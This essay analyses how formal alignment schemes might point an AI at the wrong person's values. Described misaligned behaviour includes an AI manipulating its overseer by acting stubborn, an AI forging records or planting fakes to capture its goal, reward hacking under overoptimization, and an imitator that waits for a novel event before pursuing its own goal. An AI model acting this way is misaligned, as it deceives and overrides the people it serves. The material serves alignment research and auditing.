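In Christiano's 2012 formalization, a simulated person with an unlimited computer eventually produces a number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. A commenter on the proposal asked whether the AI could use "acausal control" to make the hypothetical human output a goal that was easy to maximize. After further thought, the commenter called this a pretty strong argument against the whole idea of indirect normativity.

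The AI can influence someone who exists only in a definition if that person runs the AI's code. Two pocket calculators running the same program must show the same result for 7 × 8, although neither sends the other a signal. Similarly, if the hypothetical Alice runs the AI's code to see how it would respond to different goals, what she sees and what the AI decides are outputs of the same program, so the AI's decision determines what she sees.

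Suppose she can write a demanding goal, which the AI has a 60% chance of achieving, or an easy one, with a 99% chance. She much prefers the demanding goal, but the easy one is better than nothing. An obliging AI pursues whichever goal she writes. A stubborn AI does nothing unless the goal is easy. The AI's expected scores are:

| | Obliging AI | Stubborn AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alice runs the AI's code first | 0.6 | 0.99 |
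| Alice writes the goal without looking | 0.6 | 0 |

If Alice looks, she finds that a stubborn AI will give her nothing if she writes a demanding goal, so she settles for the easy one, and the AI benefits from being stubborn. If she doesn't look, she writes the demanding goal whether or not the AI is stubborn, so the AI does better by complying.

Another participant made essentially this point in reply to the commenter, calling it a reverse AI-box problem because the hypothetical process has to keep the AI from getting in rather than from getting out. The process should take no input from the AI and output its result blindly. Running the AI inside the process would be as unsafe as running any other unfriendly AI there.

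Christiano's design didn't require this. He described an initial program that could do anything, including simulate the original AI, and suggested that the people inside could watch the AI reasoning about them when they decided how to reward it. The participant who had proposed the blind output said the AI should influence the number by acting well, but should not influence the researchers who define how to calculate it. The original commenter thought the researchers might eventually abandon this distinction, once they understood enough theory to study the AI's responses safely.

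The blind-output rule blocks the threat in the table, but the formula can't easily enforce it. A person with an unlimited computer can simulate anything they can describe, and Alice works in the laboratory that built the AI. She also has a good reason to simulate the AI, because a goal that seems fine might have terrible results when an AI pursues it. Even without running any code, she might guess that the AI is stubborn. The team could choose someone who knows nothing about the AI's design, but that person would be worse at writing a goal for it.

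A later post, *an argument against indirect normativity*, announced a different objection that Christiano agreed was serious. The poster withheld it because the forum banned the subject it drew on. In the replies, one commenter argued that a remote attacker could use blackmail to take over any AI that reasons about logical connections of this kind, unless its designers had prepared it to resist, and that nobody yet knew how to describe such resistance precisely. Another doubted that blackmail was more than very unfair bargaining, and thought that the people inside the definition could decline to bargain until they understood how to do it well. This commenter was more worried that the AI evaluating the definition would lose a bargain itself and abandon its goal.

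Refusing to bargain would work against the stubborn AI if the AI could predict the refusal. Stubbornness would then get it 0 instead of 0.99, just as if Alice had never looked. But the AI has to expect her to refuse even after she has seen that refusing will leave her with nothing. The team can't test whether she would on the living Alice, who has never had to make such a choice.

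## Testing the pointer under stronger optimization

The same formula can select Alice when a weak AI applies it and something else when a stronger AI does. By "Alice", the team means the woman in the laboratory, but the name could also be read as referring to whatever produces the text that appears under it. With the writing assistant switched off, the two readings give the same result in nearly every test the team could run.

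Suppose the two readings disagree about one possible action in a million. An AI that considers 1,000 actions has about a 0.1% chance of finding one they disagree about. An AI that considers ten million will find about ten. It picks whichever action scores highest, so if the formula follows the second reading and one of those ten is "write all of Alice's messages for her", the AI may pick that action.

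In that example, the AI's range of actions has grown. A longer search over hypotheses can also change the referent, even if the AI does nothing in the world. The AI can use only the shortest descriptions it has found so far, so the leader may change as it keeps looking:

| Time spent searching | Alice | Ben | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 420 bits | 431 bits | 2,048 to 1 for Alice |
| A month | 404 bits | 402 bits | 4 to 1 for Ben |
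| A year | 400 bits | 390 bits | 1,024 to 1 for Ben |

An auditor who checked the result after a day would have approved the formula. The extra searching could equally have favored Alice, but nobody can tell in advance whether it will.

A more capable AI can also add candidates to the world, such as planted records or simulations of Alice. QACI's time ordering defends against this, but neither it nor restricting the AI's actions would stop a longer search from finding a simple wrong referent from before the launch.

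### Does it help to make a million fakes?

Suppose the real record of Alice has a weight of 2^−300, and the AI can plant fakes that weigh 2^−310 each. A single fake has about a thousandth of her weight. If the rule simply adds the weights up, 1,024 fakes draw level:

1,024 × 2^−310 = 2^−300

A million fakes together have 977 times the weight of the real record, or about 99.9% of the total. A machine that prints one fake a second would match the real record's weight in 17 minutes and reach a million fakes in 12 days.

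The outcome is very different if the rule needs a separate code to single out each fake. The code then has to describe the family of fakes and say which member it means. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the universal prior as the probability that a computer running random bits will output the data in question. So imagine writing the program by flipping coins. If describing the family takes 310 bits, the chance of flipping those bits is 2^−310. More flips can choose among the members, but they can't make the first 310 any likelier:

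total weight of all the fakes ≤ 2^−310

This follows from Kraft's inequality. If no code in a set is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over the set can't exceed 1. Picking out one of a million fakes takes about 20 bits on top of the description of the family, so each fake weighs only about 2^−330, and their total weight can't exceed a thousandth of Alice's. Making more fakes can help the AI approach that limit, because a code that points to a random place is more likely to hit a fake if fakes are everywhere. But to outweigh Alice, the AI has to make the family easier to describe. If it gets the description down to 290 bits, the limit rises to 1,024 times Alice's weight.

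An auditor therefore has to find out whether a formula adds weights together or applies a penalty for each address. QACI does some of both. It penalizes programs for their length, but it adds up the weights of fakes that share a decoder.

### A tenth of the weight can decide the outcome

As the earlier rival with 0.1% of the weight showed, a mixture can go wrong without any fakes. Whether it does may depend on how hard the AI searches. Give the right reading of "Alice" a weight of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1:

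| | Right reading | Wrong reading | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extreme option | −1 | 20 | 1.1 |

The AI takes the extreme option, which the woman in the laboratory would hate, because its expected value is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 20 = 1.1, compared with 1 for the ordinary option. A weaker AI with the same weights would take the ordinary option if it couldn't find anything that the wrong reading rates above 19. Years of good behavior from a weaker AI are therefore little evidence about how a stronger one will behave.

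How much damage this does depends on how large the disagreements can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a related result. When a measure differs from the true goal, whether pushing it too far is useless or harmful depends on how likely very large differences are.

Leake and Persson's 0-to-1 limit on scores removes the extreme option's advantage. That option can now total at most 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, against 1 for the ordinary option. When no option is perfect, the wrong reading can still lead to a worse outcome for Alice, but by at most 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11 on her scale.

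Whether 0.11 is a small loss depends on what the scale covers. If 0 stands for human extinction and 1 for the best future an advanced civilization could build, the present world might score 0.05. An AI that could fully satisfy the wrong reading, but couldn't yet do much for Alice, would then accept extinction, because that would score 0.1 in total, while leaving things as they are would score at most 0.045 if the wrong reading gives nothing. A much stronger AI could give Alice a future that scores close to 1 on her reading. Losing 0.11 from that would still leave her far better off than she is today, so bounded scores protect her least when the AI is of intermediate strength.

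### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens, all of which can affect a pointer:

| Variant | What goes wrong | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The top scores are partly luck | The AI overrates its favorite plan for her |
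| Extremal | The highest scores occur where the old relationship no longer holds | Text under her name stops reflecting her wishes once an AI can write all of it |
| Causal | Intervening breaks the link between measure and goal | The AI edits her file instead of helping her |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the measure | A rival plants diary entries before the launch |

Regressional error is the mildest kind. If a plan's true value and the error in its score vary equally around zero, a plan that scores 6 is worth 3 on average. It is still a better bet than one that scores 4, so the AI makes the right choice but overestimates how well it will turn out. Demski and Garrabrant think Bayes' rule can handle this kind of error. They worry more about extremal error, because the optimizer's behavior may change sharply with little or no warning.

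Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Below that limit, the gauge matches the wind speed, so even a thousand calm days won't reveal the problem. Similarly, the team learned from the recorded week only how the two readings of "Alice" behave when nobody was trying to make them differ.

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong applies the same idea to searches like the one in Christiano's 2012 scheme. Suppose people inspect possible futures and choose the one they like best. A siren world is a future that looks irresistible but hides something terrible. Armstrong first imagines an evil AI designing one, then points out that no designer is needed, because an unlimited search will find such a future if it is possible.

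Armstrong accepts that good futures may outnumber siren worlds, since hiding horrors takes a lot of machinery. Armstrong is more worried about "marketing worlds", which are the best possible at impressing the inspector and hide nothing in particular. To show why they would score higher than good futures, Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for a human observer's approval. One has a population of happy, independent people, and the other has puppets that it can make feel, or appear to feel, anything. The one with puppets will get the higher score because it can devote everything to the score.

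For a pointer that relies on Alice's judgment of each future, this is partly an error of reference. A different version of Alice judges each future, the one who has just sat through its presentation. The search selects the future whose Alice is most enthusiastic, and she may have little in common with the woman the team recorded.

### Over-optimization in trained systems

Researchers have measured something similar in language models, which often learn from a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a second, "gold" reward model in place of human raters. As training moved the language model away from its starting point, the gold score rose at first, then leveled off or fell.

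The same pattern appears in newer systems whose judges mark answers against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its best independent score, 31.2%, at about step 240. Over the next 360 steps, the score from its training judge rose to 72%, while the independent score fell to about 28%. A model trained on science questions lost 22 points from its peak. *MetaRubric* (2026) identified one cause: the judge sometimes gave high marks for information that was missing from the answer, so training reward rose while the answers met fewer of the criteria.

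Optimizing a wrong measure doesn't always make outcomes worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every option correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain ways of choosing among a model's answers, more optimization always helps, always hurts, or has an effect that reverses once. A pointer that selected Ben would do Alice no harm if Ben ranked every outcome exactly as she does. The harm comes when the AI is good at finding the outcomes they disagree about.

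*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before they answer with judges that answer straight away. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of examples, but when both kinds trained models to write fiction and other creative texts, the models trained by the quick judges reached higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. A small follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. A team's list of boundary cases for Alice is also a fixed test, so a selection rule that does better on it may still hold up worse once an AI starts optimizing the result.

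None of these experiments included a formal value pointer. The errors in their measures concerned the quality of a text, not whose values to serve, and in most cases the "true" score came from another model. The results make a similar rise and fall plausible for pointers, but they don't show where the turning point would be. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately, so their curves might not hold for stronger models.

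### A stronger AI also knows Alice better

The case for optimism is that an AI strong enough to find loopholes is also strong enough to identify Alice. It can tell from the typing rhythm that Ben wrote three words of a paragraph, recognize a forged diary, and notice that Alice was feverish on Thursday. If someone proved Kosoy's agreement conjecture, part of this hope would become a theorem.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, provide what may be the best argument for using a pointer, although they were studying a different question. They consider a very capable AI with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, such a goal is safe only if it contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. In rough terms, the requirement is:

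bits needed ≥ bits to identify one safe outcome × number of safe outcomes the AI needs to know about

The second factor is there because many safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the AI needs alternatives. In the example of an AI that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the AI might need millions or billions of outcomes. The basic proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which surely exaggerates the problem. But even a much shorter description could be too long for any team to write.

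A pointer can avoid the requirement because the proof assumes that the designers' message is the AI's only source of information about what people want. A formula that successfully picks out Alice can be short, since the AI gets the rest of that information from her.

If the formula picks out the wrong thing, the harm depends on what that thing is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund et al., 2026) compares the value of deploying no AI with the value of pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. Pursuing the unrelated goal is typically far worse, because the AI undoes benefits that people have already built up. By Alice's standards, an AI that served Ben would probably do better than an AI with an unrelated goal, since she and Ben both want breathable air and a working freezer. An AI that served her thirst, or served a counterfeit written by an alien, might do no better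 than the one with the unrelated goal.

How much an AI's knowledge helps depends on whether the problem is uncertainty or ambiguity. Better evidence can answer whether Alice or Ben typed a paragraph. But whether sentences that the assistant finished and Alice accepted count as hers depends on what the team means by "Alice", and an AI could know every physical fact without being able to answer that. A team can sort its open questions by asking which ones would remain even for an AI that also had unlimited computing power. The team must settle those in the formula.

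A finished formula is in a sense unambiguous because it always returns some result, but it can be unclear whether the formula matches what the team meant.

The wrong reading's weight of 0.1 in the earlier calculation could come from either source. If it reflects uncertainty, 20 bits of evidence against the wrong reading would raise the score the extreme option needs from 19 to about 19 million. If both readings predict exactly the same evidence, or the team wrote the weights into the formula as a compromise, the required score stays at 19 however much evidence arrives.

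Even where evidence helps, it may help slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much a model can gain from more human comparisons between answers. They derived this rule and found that it fitted their experiments well:

best achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far training may move the model from its starting point. If K isn't the limit, raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases the gain by only about 40%, because the gain grows in proportion to √log M. The rule also implies that K should grow only about as fast as log M, because a larger K risks over-optimization. The comparisons came from a large reward model rather than from people, and concerned the quality of answers. If anything similar holds for pointers, a team can't assume that evidence about Alice will keep pace with the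 AI's growing range of actions.

### An AI too weak to find Alice

If strength helps an AI understand the pointer, a weak AI may not understand it at all. The example of hashed brain scans in the 2012 discussion of Christiano's scheme was meant to show this. It is deliberately extreme, because a hash reveals nothing until someone breaks it. Real brain scans and keystrokes would reveal information gradually, and even a crude model of Alice would predict that she doesn't want to be tortured. So we can learn little from the example about how weak an AI would have to be before it couldn't use a correct pointer.

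The AI's behavior in the meantime matters more. Suppose it knows only that its goal depends on the output of some huge calculation. More computers would help with almost any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them before finding out what Alice thinks of the result. One participant in the discussion feared that such an AI might use up the universe to work out its goal. Another replied that an AI clever enough to take over the world should also see that it ought to do so without destroying anything. That reply is reasonable only if the AI's abilities all improve together. The second participant worried more that an AI with realistic computing power wouldn't manage to do anything.

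Ideally, then, the AI would be good at working out who Alice is before it could reach the options on which the readings disagree.

### Limiting the search

One way to arrange that is to limit how hard the AI optimizes its actions. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designers supply, there is some goal and some limited amount of optimization with which having the AI is better than having no AI, provided that some of the actions that initially look equally good are better than others. The theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, doesn't specify the right amount of optimization.

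Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might choose, ranks them by the AI's goal, and picks at random from the top-ranked fraction. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that a human assistant might follow involves forging Alice's file, and forgery scores highest. A maximizer always forges the file, while a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10% of plans and forges it about once in 1,000 tries. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of choosing from the original distribution. A 0.01-quantilizer finds higher-scoring plans, but the limit rises to a hundred times.

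The limit applies to a single choice, and ordinary quantilizers do badly over repeated choices. If each of ten decisions can make a harmful step ten times as likely, a harmful ten-step plan can become ten billion times as likely. *When to use quantilization* shows that the guarantee also disappears if the effects that the goal leaves out can include unlimited benefits as well as unlimited harms. A person's ordinary behavior might be safe on average only because rare, enormous benefits balance rare, enormous harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harms while discarding the benefits. In that case, only straightforward imitation preserves the guarantee.

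Imitation has its own weakness when the AI learns it from data. Cohen and colleagues consider a predictor that has watched a trusted person for years, and an AI that must stay close to the predictor's expectations:

1. For every program that predicts the person well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs, and then pursues the AI's goal.
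2. Until the event, no data can distinguish the two programs, so the predictor has to give the longer one some weight.
3. The AI waits for the event and then acts as the longer program predicts.

If the switch takes 60 bits to describe, the AI can make it with an allowance of about 60 bits of deviation over its lifetime, no matter how much data the predictor had. More data only makes simple new events rarer, and does so extremely slowly. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model under such a constraint, it exploited the predictor's failure to rule out simple behavior, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. The theorem is weaker for a goal with a long description, and a formula that contains a week of recordings is very long. Cohen and colleagues propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet run it in full.

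Armstrong suggests limiting the options instead. Someone who optimizes over 1,000 random futures is very unlikely to encounter a siren world, but is also unlikely to find a good future, which might require searching a trillion. If people choose 25 yes-or-no decisions because they matter, those decisions produce only 2^25 futures, or about 33 million. This approach works only if none of the decisions is to switch on an AI that optimizes for the inspector's approval.

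All such limits reduce performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that a general reduction in optimization is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because it weakens harmless plans along with harmful ones. The paper is more favorable to limiting how far ahead an AI's training rewards it for planning, which removes the incentive for elaborate schemes while leaving short-term performance intact. In Alice's case, this could discourage a year-long campaign to forge her records, but not a forgery that earns the AI reward within the hour.

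Restrictions on actions also come too late if the search over hypotheses has already replaced Alice with Ben. A quantilizer would then pursue Ben's goals, only less aggressively. The team could check for this by running the selection rule with ten times the computing power, then a hundred times, to see whether it selects a different hypothesis. The team could also have the AI search for the actions on which two readings of "Alice" differ most, and settle those cases before launch. Neither test covers a search larger than the team can run, and the launched AI may eventually run one.

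## Comparing the schemes: which is exposed to which error

None of the five schemes is safe against all five wrong referents. In this table, "exposed" means the formula has no defense against the error, and "partly guarded" means its defense has a known gap. "Excluded" means the definition rules the error out, and "passed on" means someone outside the formula has to prevent it.

| Scheme | Another agent | A part or a larger system | A counterfeit | A bad state | The AI itself |
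|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's formalization | Passed on: the team chooses whose brain to scan | Exposed: a universe may be shorter than a brain | Exposed: it can fit the scans and differ elsewhere | Partly guarded: the scan has a date, but the later setting may disturb her | Exposed: the simulated person can run the AI |
| QACI | Exposed: whoever answers counts | Exposed: everything that shapes the answer counts | Partly guarded: two observations help locate our world | Partly guarded: the week predates the AI but may be a bad one | Partly guarded: time order, with loopholes |
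| PreDCA | Partly guarded: Alice must be the one watching | Exposed: overlapping candidates compete | Partly guarded: coarse simulations remain unsolved | Partly guarded: earlier harm still counts | Excluded: nothing the AI creates can be its precursor |
| MetaEthical.AI | Passed on: someone labels the brains | Passed on: someone decides where each brain ends | Passed on: someone vouches for the model | Partly guarded: the filter needs intact criteria | Passed on: an AI may build the model |
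| Assistance games | Exposed: anyone can use her channel | Passed on: designers define the channel | Exposed: same behavior, different goals | Partly guarded: if the model includes the pressure | Partly guarded: if the AI knows what it typed |

Only one of the 25 cells is an exclusion. It covers only what the new AI makes, so it doesn't cover an older model that the team retrained to produce the new AI.

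Counting cells is a poor way to rank the schemes. MetaEthical.AI is never marked "exposed", but only because it leaves four of the five problems to its supplier. The verdicts are also judgments about definitions, most of which nobody can run, so they don't measure how often each error would happen.

The boundaries column is the weakest, because no scheme has even a partial guard there. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists choices that are still open. A person's inputs and outputs might be light on the retina and muscle contractions, or voltages at the surface of the brain or the cortex. Inner monologue might or might not count. Kosoy hopes that a mathematical agent detector will settle this, but doesn't know what it would return for a human.

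### Fixing the person in the past

PreDCA and QACI both use a person from before the AI existed, which guards against manipulation but makes the AI depend on whatever evidence of her survives. Fixing the person also makes a wrong choice hard to correct. Kosoy lists this among PreDCA's main weaknesses, because once the AI is confident that it has found its user, it defers to that user only as far as the inferred utility function demands. If it has settled on Ben, Alice's protests have no special authority. QACI leaves even less room for correction. Leake describes an AI that takes a single action and halts, and expects that action to be building and launching a better AI. The team might discover the mistake only once the successor is running.

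Leake responds to the worry about locking in somebody's values by arguing that a reasonable user wouldn't ask for anything narrow. The user would ask for people to be able to reflect and choose their own values, not for everyone to watch the most popular television show of 2023. This is a good argument if the pointer has found a human, because Ben might well ask for the same thing as Alice, and she would then lose little. It gives no protection against an answer that an AI planted.

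A date before the launch may still be too late. Christiano warned in a 2011 essay that people who realize others are trying to formalize their behavior may deliberately change it. Alice knows what the week of recordings is for, so she has a reason to appear more patient and generous than she is. Her emails from five years earlier are more candid, but they provide less data and have no accompanying brain scans.

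### Choosing whoever is nearest

A rule that favors the nearest agent excludes distant candidates such as Alice's grandmother, but it tends to rank software connected by cable above a person sitting in a chair.

QACI's preference for early records has a similar drawback. In Leake and Persson's sketch of physics, weight falls with the square of the time elapsed. Suppose Alice's laptop signs every draft she saves, and her first complete formula is ready an hour after the question arrives. She spends the rest of the day finding its mistakes and saves the final version after 24 hours. If one decoder can read both files, the draft outweighs the final version by:

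24² = 576 to 1

The formula would have identified the right woman but used the answer she rejected. The team can prevent this by having the laptop sign only the final version.

### Supplying the person by hand

When engineers give the AI a labeled brain model, there is no search that could unexpectedly return Ben. The engineers can still attach the wrong label, but ordinary checks work well against this error. If two people check the label independently and each misses one error in 100, together they miss one in 10,000. Running a faulty selection rule twice doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake both times.

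Supplying the label is easier than supplying the complete causal model, which has 100 trillion connections that nobody can inspect by eye. Another AI would probably build the model, and the team would have to trust it not to label a model of its own invention as Alice. Kosoy once argued that requiring whole-brain emulation before giving an AI its values was far too risky. That seems right for any team in a hurry, but if a team already had a well-tested emulation, supplying it by hand would be safer than any of the searches.

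Assistance games require less of the supplier, who only has to connect a channel. For example, designers could tell the AI to learn from whatever a certain person posts on Facebook. This is easy to specify, but the AI would treat anyone who steals the password as that person. Pointing at the person's brain instead avoids this problem, but others could still manipulate the person.

### Collecting richer data

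A year of recordings rules out strangers better than a week does, but more recordings of the same kind don't help rule out a faithful counterfeit.

More sensors can also create new candidates. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a hypothetical case in which designers attach sensors to someone's muscles and send the signals to an AI. The AI might learn to point at the muscles or at the sensors.

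Fresh questions help more than further recording, provided that the team can put them to both Alice and the candidate. Suppose a counterfeit would answer 1% of all possible questions differently from Alice. The chance that 300 random questions expose it is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If it differs on only one question in a million, the chance drops to 0.03%. A model that is wrong by accident will often fail such a test, but a simulator that wants to pass could answer everything correctly except the question that sets the AI's goal.

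### Mixing, picking or refusing

After the search, the AI may be left with two candidates and no way to tell which is Alice. Suppose one has 60% of the weight and the other, a counterfeit or Alice herself, has 40%. Each has a favorite plan, which it scores 1 and the other scores 0. Both give a compromise plan 0.7, and both give doing nothing 0.2. Alice then gets:

| Rule | The leader is Alice | The leader is the counterfeit |
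|---|---|---|
| Pick the leader | 1 | 0 |
| Mix by weight | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Refuse to act | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The compromise scores 0.7 in the mixture, ahead of the leader's favorite plan at 0.6. Choosing the compromise loses Alice 0.3 if the leader was right and gains her 0.7 if it was wrong. This protection disappears if the leader has 80% of the weight, because its favorite then scores 0.8 and mixing gives the same result as picking. It also disappears if no plan suits both candidates reasonably well. A team that wants protection in those cases needs a bargaining rule, or a floor below which no plausible candidate's score may fall, though such a floor would also protect counterfeits.

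Refusing looks bad here only because the wrong plan leaves Alice with 0. Suppose it leaves her with −10 instead, and let p be the probability that the leader is Alice. Picking the leader beats refusing only if:

p − 10(1 − p) > 0.2

So p has to exceed about 93%. When the wrong referent would be a disaster, refusing is the better choice even at 90% confidence.

Refusing to act when candidates disagree doesn't help if they agree and are all wrong. It also lets anyone who can plant one plausible counterfeit stop the AI from acting at all. And doing nothing is worth 0.2 only if the world stays as it is. Kosoy, speaking also for the research group CORAL, hopes to build a superintelligence based on PreDCA's successor, but only once the theory is far more developed and researchers have validated its assumptions extensively, both in theory and on scaled-down models. Waiting for even stronger validation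 must also have become infeasible, because other projects are about to produce unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause. Kosoy would support a global moratorium that also bound CORAL, but without one, the group doesn't promise to wait for academic consensus. These conditions are demanding, but each group would have to judge for itself when its rivals had left it no time to wait.

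An AI can also ask instead of refusing, like the imitator that Cohen and colleagues proposed. The imitator keeps several hypotheses about how a person would act, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person. Suppose one hypothesis assigns a 90% probability to Alice approving a plan, and another assigns 20%. The imitator approves the plan 20% of the time, rejects it 10% of the time, and asks her the remaining 70%. If the two probabilities were 90% and 85%, it would ask only 5% of the time.

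If an accurate model is among those compared, the AI never takes an action with a higher probability than Alice would. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about this approach, compares how probable increasingly unlikely events would be if the imitator acted the whole time with how probable they would be if the demonstrator did. This is valuable protection against rare disasters, but it takes Alice's time and works only if the question reaches her, so the team must already have a reliable way to contact her.

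Leake faced a similar choice in QACI, where the user can pass work on to further runs of the same week. If 100 runs each searched for the question separately, with a 1% chance of finding the wrong thing, there would be a 63% chance that at least one went wrong. Leake therefore searches for the question once and gives the resulting location to every later run, which leaves a 99% chance that all of them are right and a 1% chance that all are wrong. Sharing the location is better for a chain in which one bad run ruins everything after it. Separate searches might be safer in a network built to catch bad runs, because some good runs would almost certainly remain to catch them.

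### Telling a trained model whom to serve

A team could skip the formula and tell a trained model, "Serve Alice, the chemist who ran this laboratory in June." This is an informal pointer. It relies on the model's learned concept of Alice, just as the same instruction to a colleague would rely on the colleague's concept of her.

An informal pointer does well in the column where every formal scheme is weak. The model already has a concept of a living human, and nobody needs to explain that Alice's thirst isn't a person. Once "living human" is available as a building block, singling out one of eight billion takes only:

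log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 33 bits

The model may also account for how a threat or a fever makes Alice's words less reliable. The earlier cases of the email agents and the Finnish author suggest that it is worse at distinguishing her from other people who write to it. It has no built-in defense against text that an AI wrote under her name.

*Is Metaethics Unnecessary Given Intent-Aligned AI?* comes close to arguing that plain language is enough. The post imagines a superintelligence that is "intent-aligned", meaning it tries to do what its user wants, and whose user gives it one command, "maximize ethical goodness". According to the post, this would produce a pretty amazing world even if the user had no solid theory of ethics, as long as the user held some common-sense democratic view and wasn't lying about it. The argument still applies to users who want to give more commands, because the one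 command could be to obey certain people from then on.

That last command is an informal pointer, and the post assumes the hard part is already solved, because an AI can't try to do what its user wants unless it already tracks the right user, in the right state. If someone had built such an AI, a formal pointer would indeed add little, but the argument doesn't show how to build one.

Other reasons for using plain language don't depend on that assumption. Christiano has advised against using either a definition of a human mind or a passage of text to specify values. He thought both were better used to convey something less fragile, such as "do whatever it is that people want", along with the advice to ask people when the time comes. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer, pointed out that researchers can test short-term predictions about people against what those people do. A procedure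 for extracting someone's values can't be tested this way, so nobody would know if it was wrong. A commenter on Leake's dialogue objected that QACI probably needs a strongly superintelligent AI before it works at all, whereas a good plan should start working gradually as developers increase the AI's capabilities.

Taylor's point is the strongest of these. A team can ask a language model a thousand times who sent a message and count the mistakes, but no one can test PreDCA that way.

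On the other hand, there is evidence that learned descriptions of people can be too vague. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reported that existing methods for inferring a user's preferences often produce generic descriptions that miss what is individual about the person. The paper studied writing assistants, so it doesn't show that a model would serve the wrong person. But an AI that served a typical chemist in place of Alice would be serving the wrong person, and Alice might not notice until she disagreed with what a typical chemist would want.

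A formal definition also allows a precise standard of success. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it approximately maximizes its user's utility function, as judged by the user's own beliefs. A theorem showing that an AI meets this standard would cover untested situations, which even a thousand questions to a language model cannot do. The theorem would still depend on the definition of "user", so if that definition picked out Ben, the theorem would show only that the AI was aligned with Ben.

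A formula also needs something to carry it out, and the best candidates today are trained models. Soto worried that a realistic AI would search its hypotheses with heuristics, and that flawed heuristics could favor a subtly wrong model of the user. Kosoy replied that the AI would instead use an algorithm proven, or at least conjectured, to converge on the correct hypothesis. Until such an algorithm exists, a team that gives a formula to a trained model is relying on the model's learned concepts anyway.

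The two approaches can also support each other. For ordinary software, *ai alignment at which abstraction level* suggests having AI systems help people write unambiguous formal specifications, which then remain as a standard for auditing. For Alice, a language model could similarly propose hundreds of boundary cases and a draft definition, and the team would approve both before launch. Dates, time order and the exclusion of the AI's own creations are the parts most worth writing formally, since an AI under pressure to score well could otherwise reinterpret them. The concept of a living person is probably better learned, because nobody has managed to write it down.

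### An audit list

Nobody can run the three searching schemes in full, so an auditor would have to try these checks on small versions of them.

| Scheme | First question | Observation that shows a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's formalization | Does the winning program respond to input it has never received? | It replays the recorded week whatever the question, or contradicts Alice's answer to a fresh one |
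| QACI | What could change the answer file besides Alice? | The answer changes when someone replaces her writing assistant, or the file dates from after the launch |
| PreDCA | Who or what took in the AI's first outputs? | The logs show another agent receiving more of them than Alice, or the inferred goal fails to predict her earlier choices |
| MetaEthical.AI | Who built and labeled the brain model, and when? | The model labeled "Alice" answers new questions as Ben does |
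| Assistance games | Who can act through the human's channel? | The AI's estimate of what Alice wants shifts while she is away on vacation |
| Informal pointer | What does the model treat as proof that a message is from Alice? | It credits her with an order that Ben sent and signed with her name |
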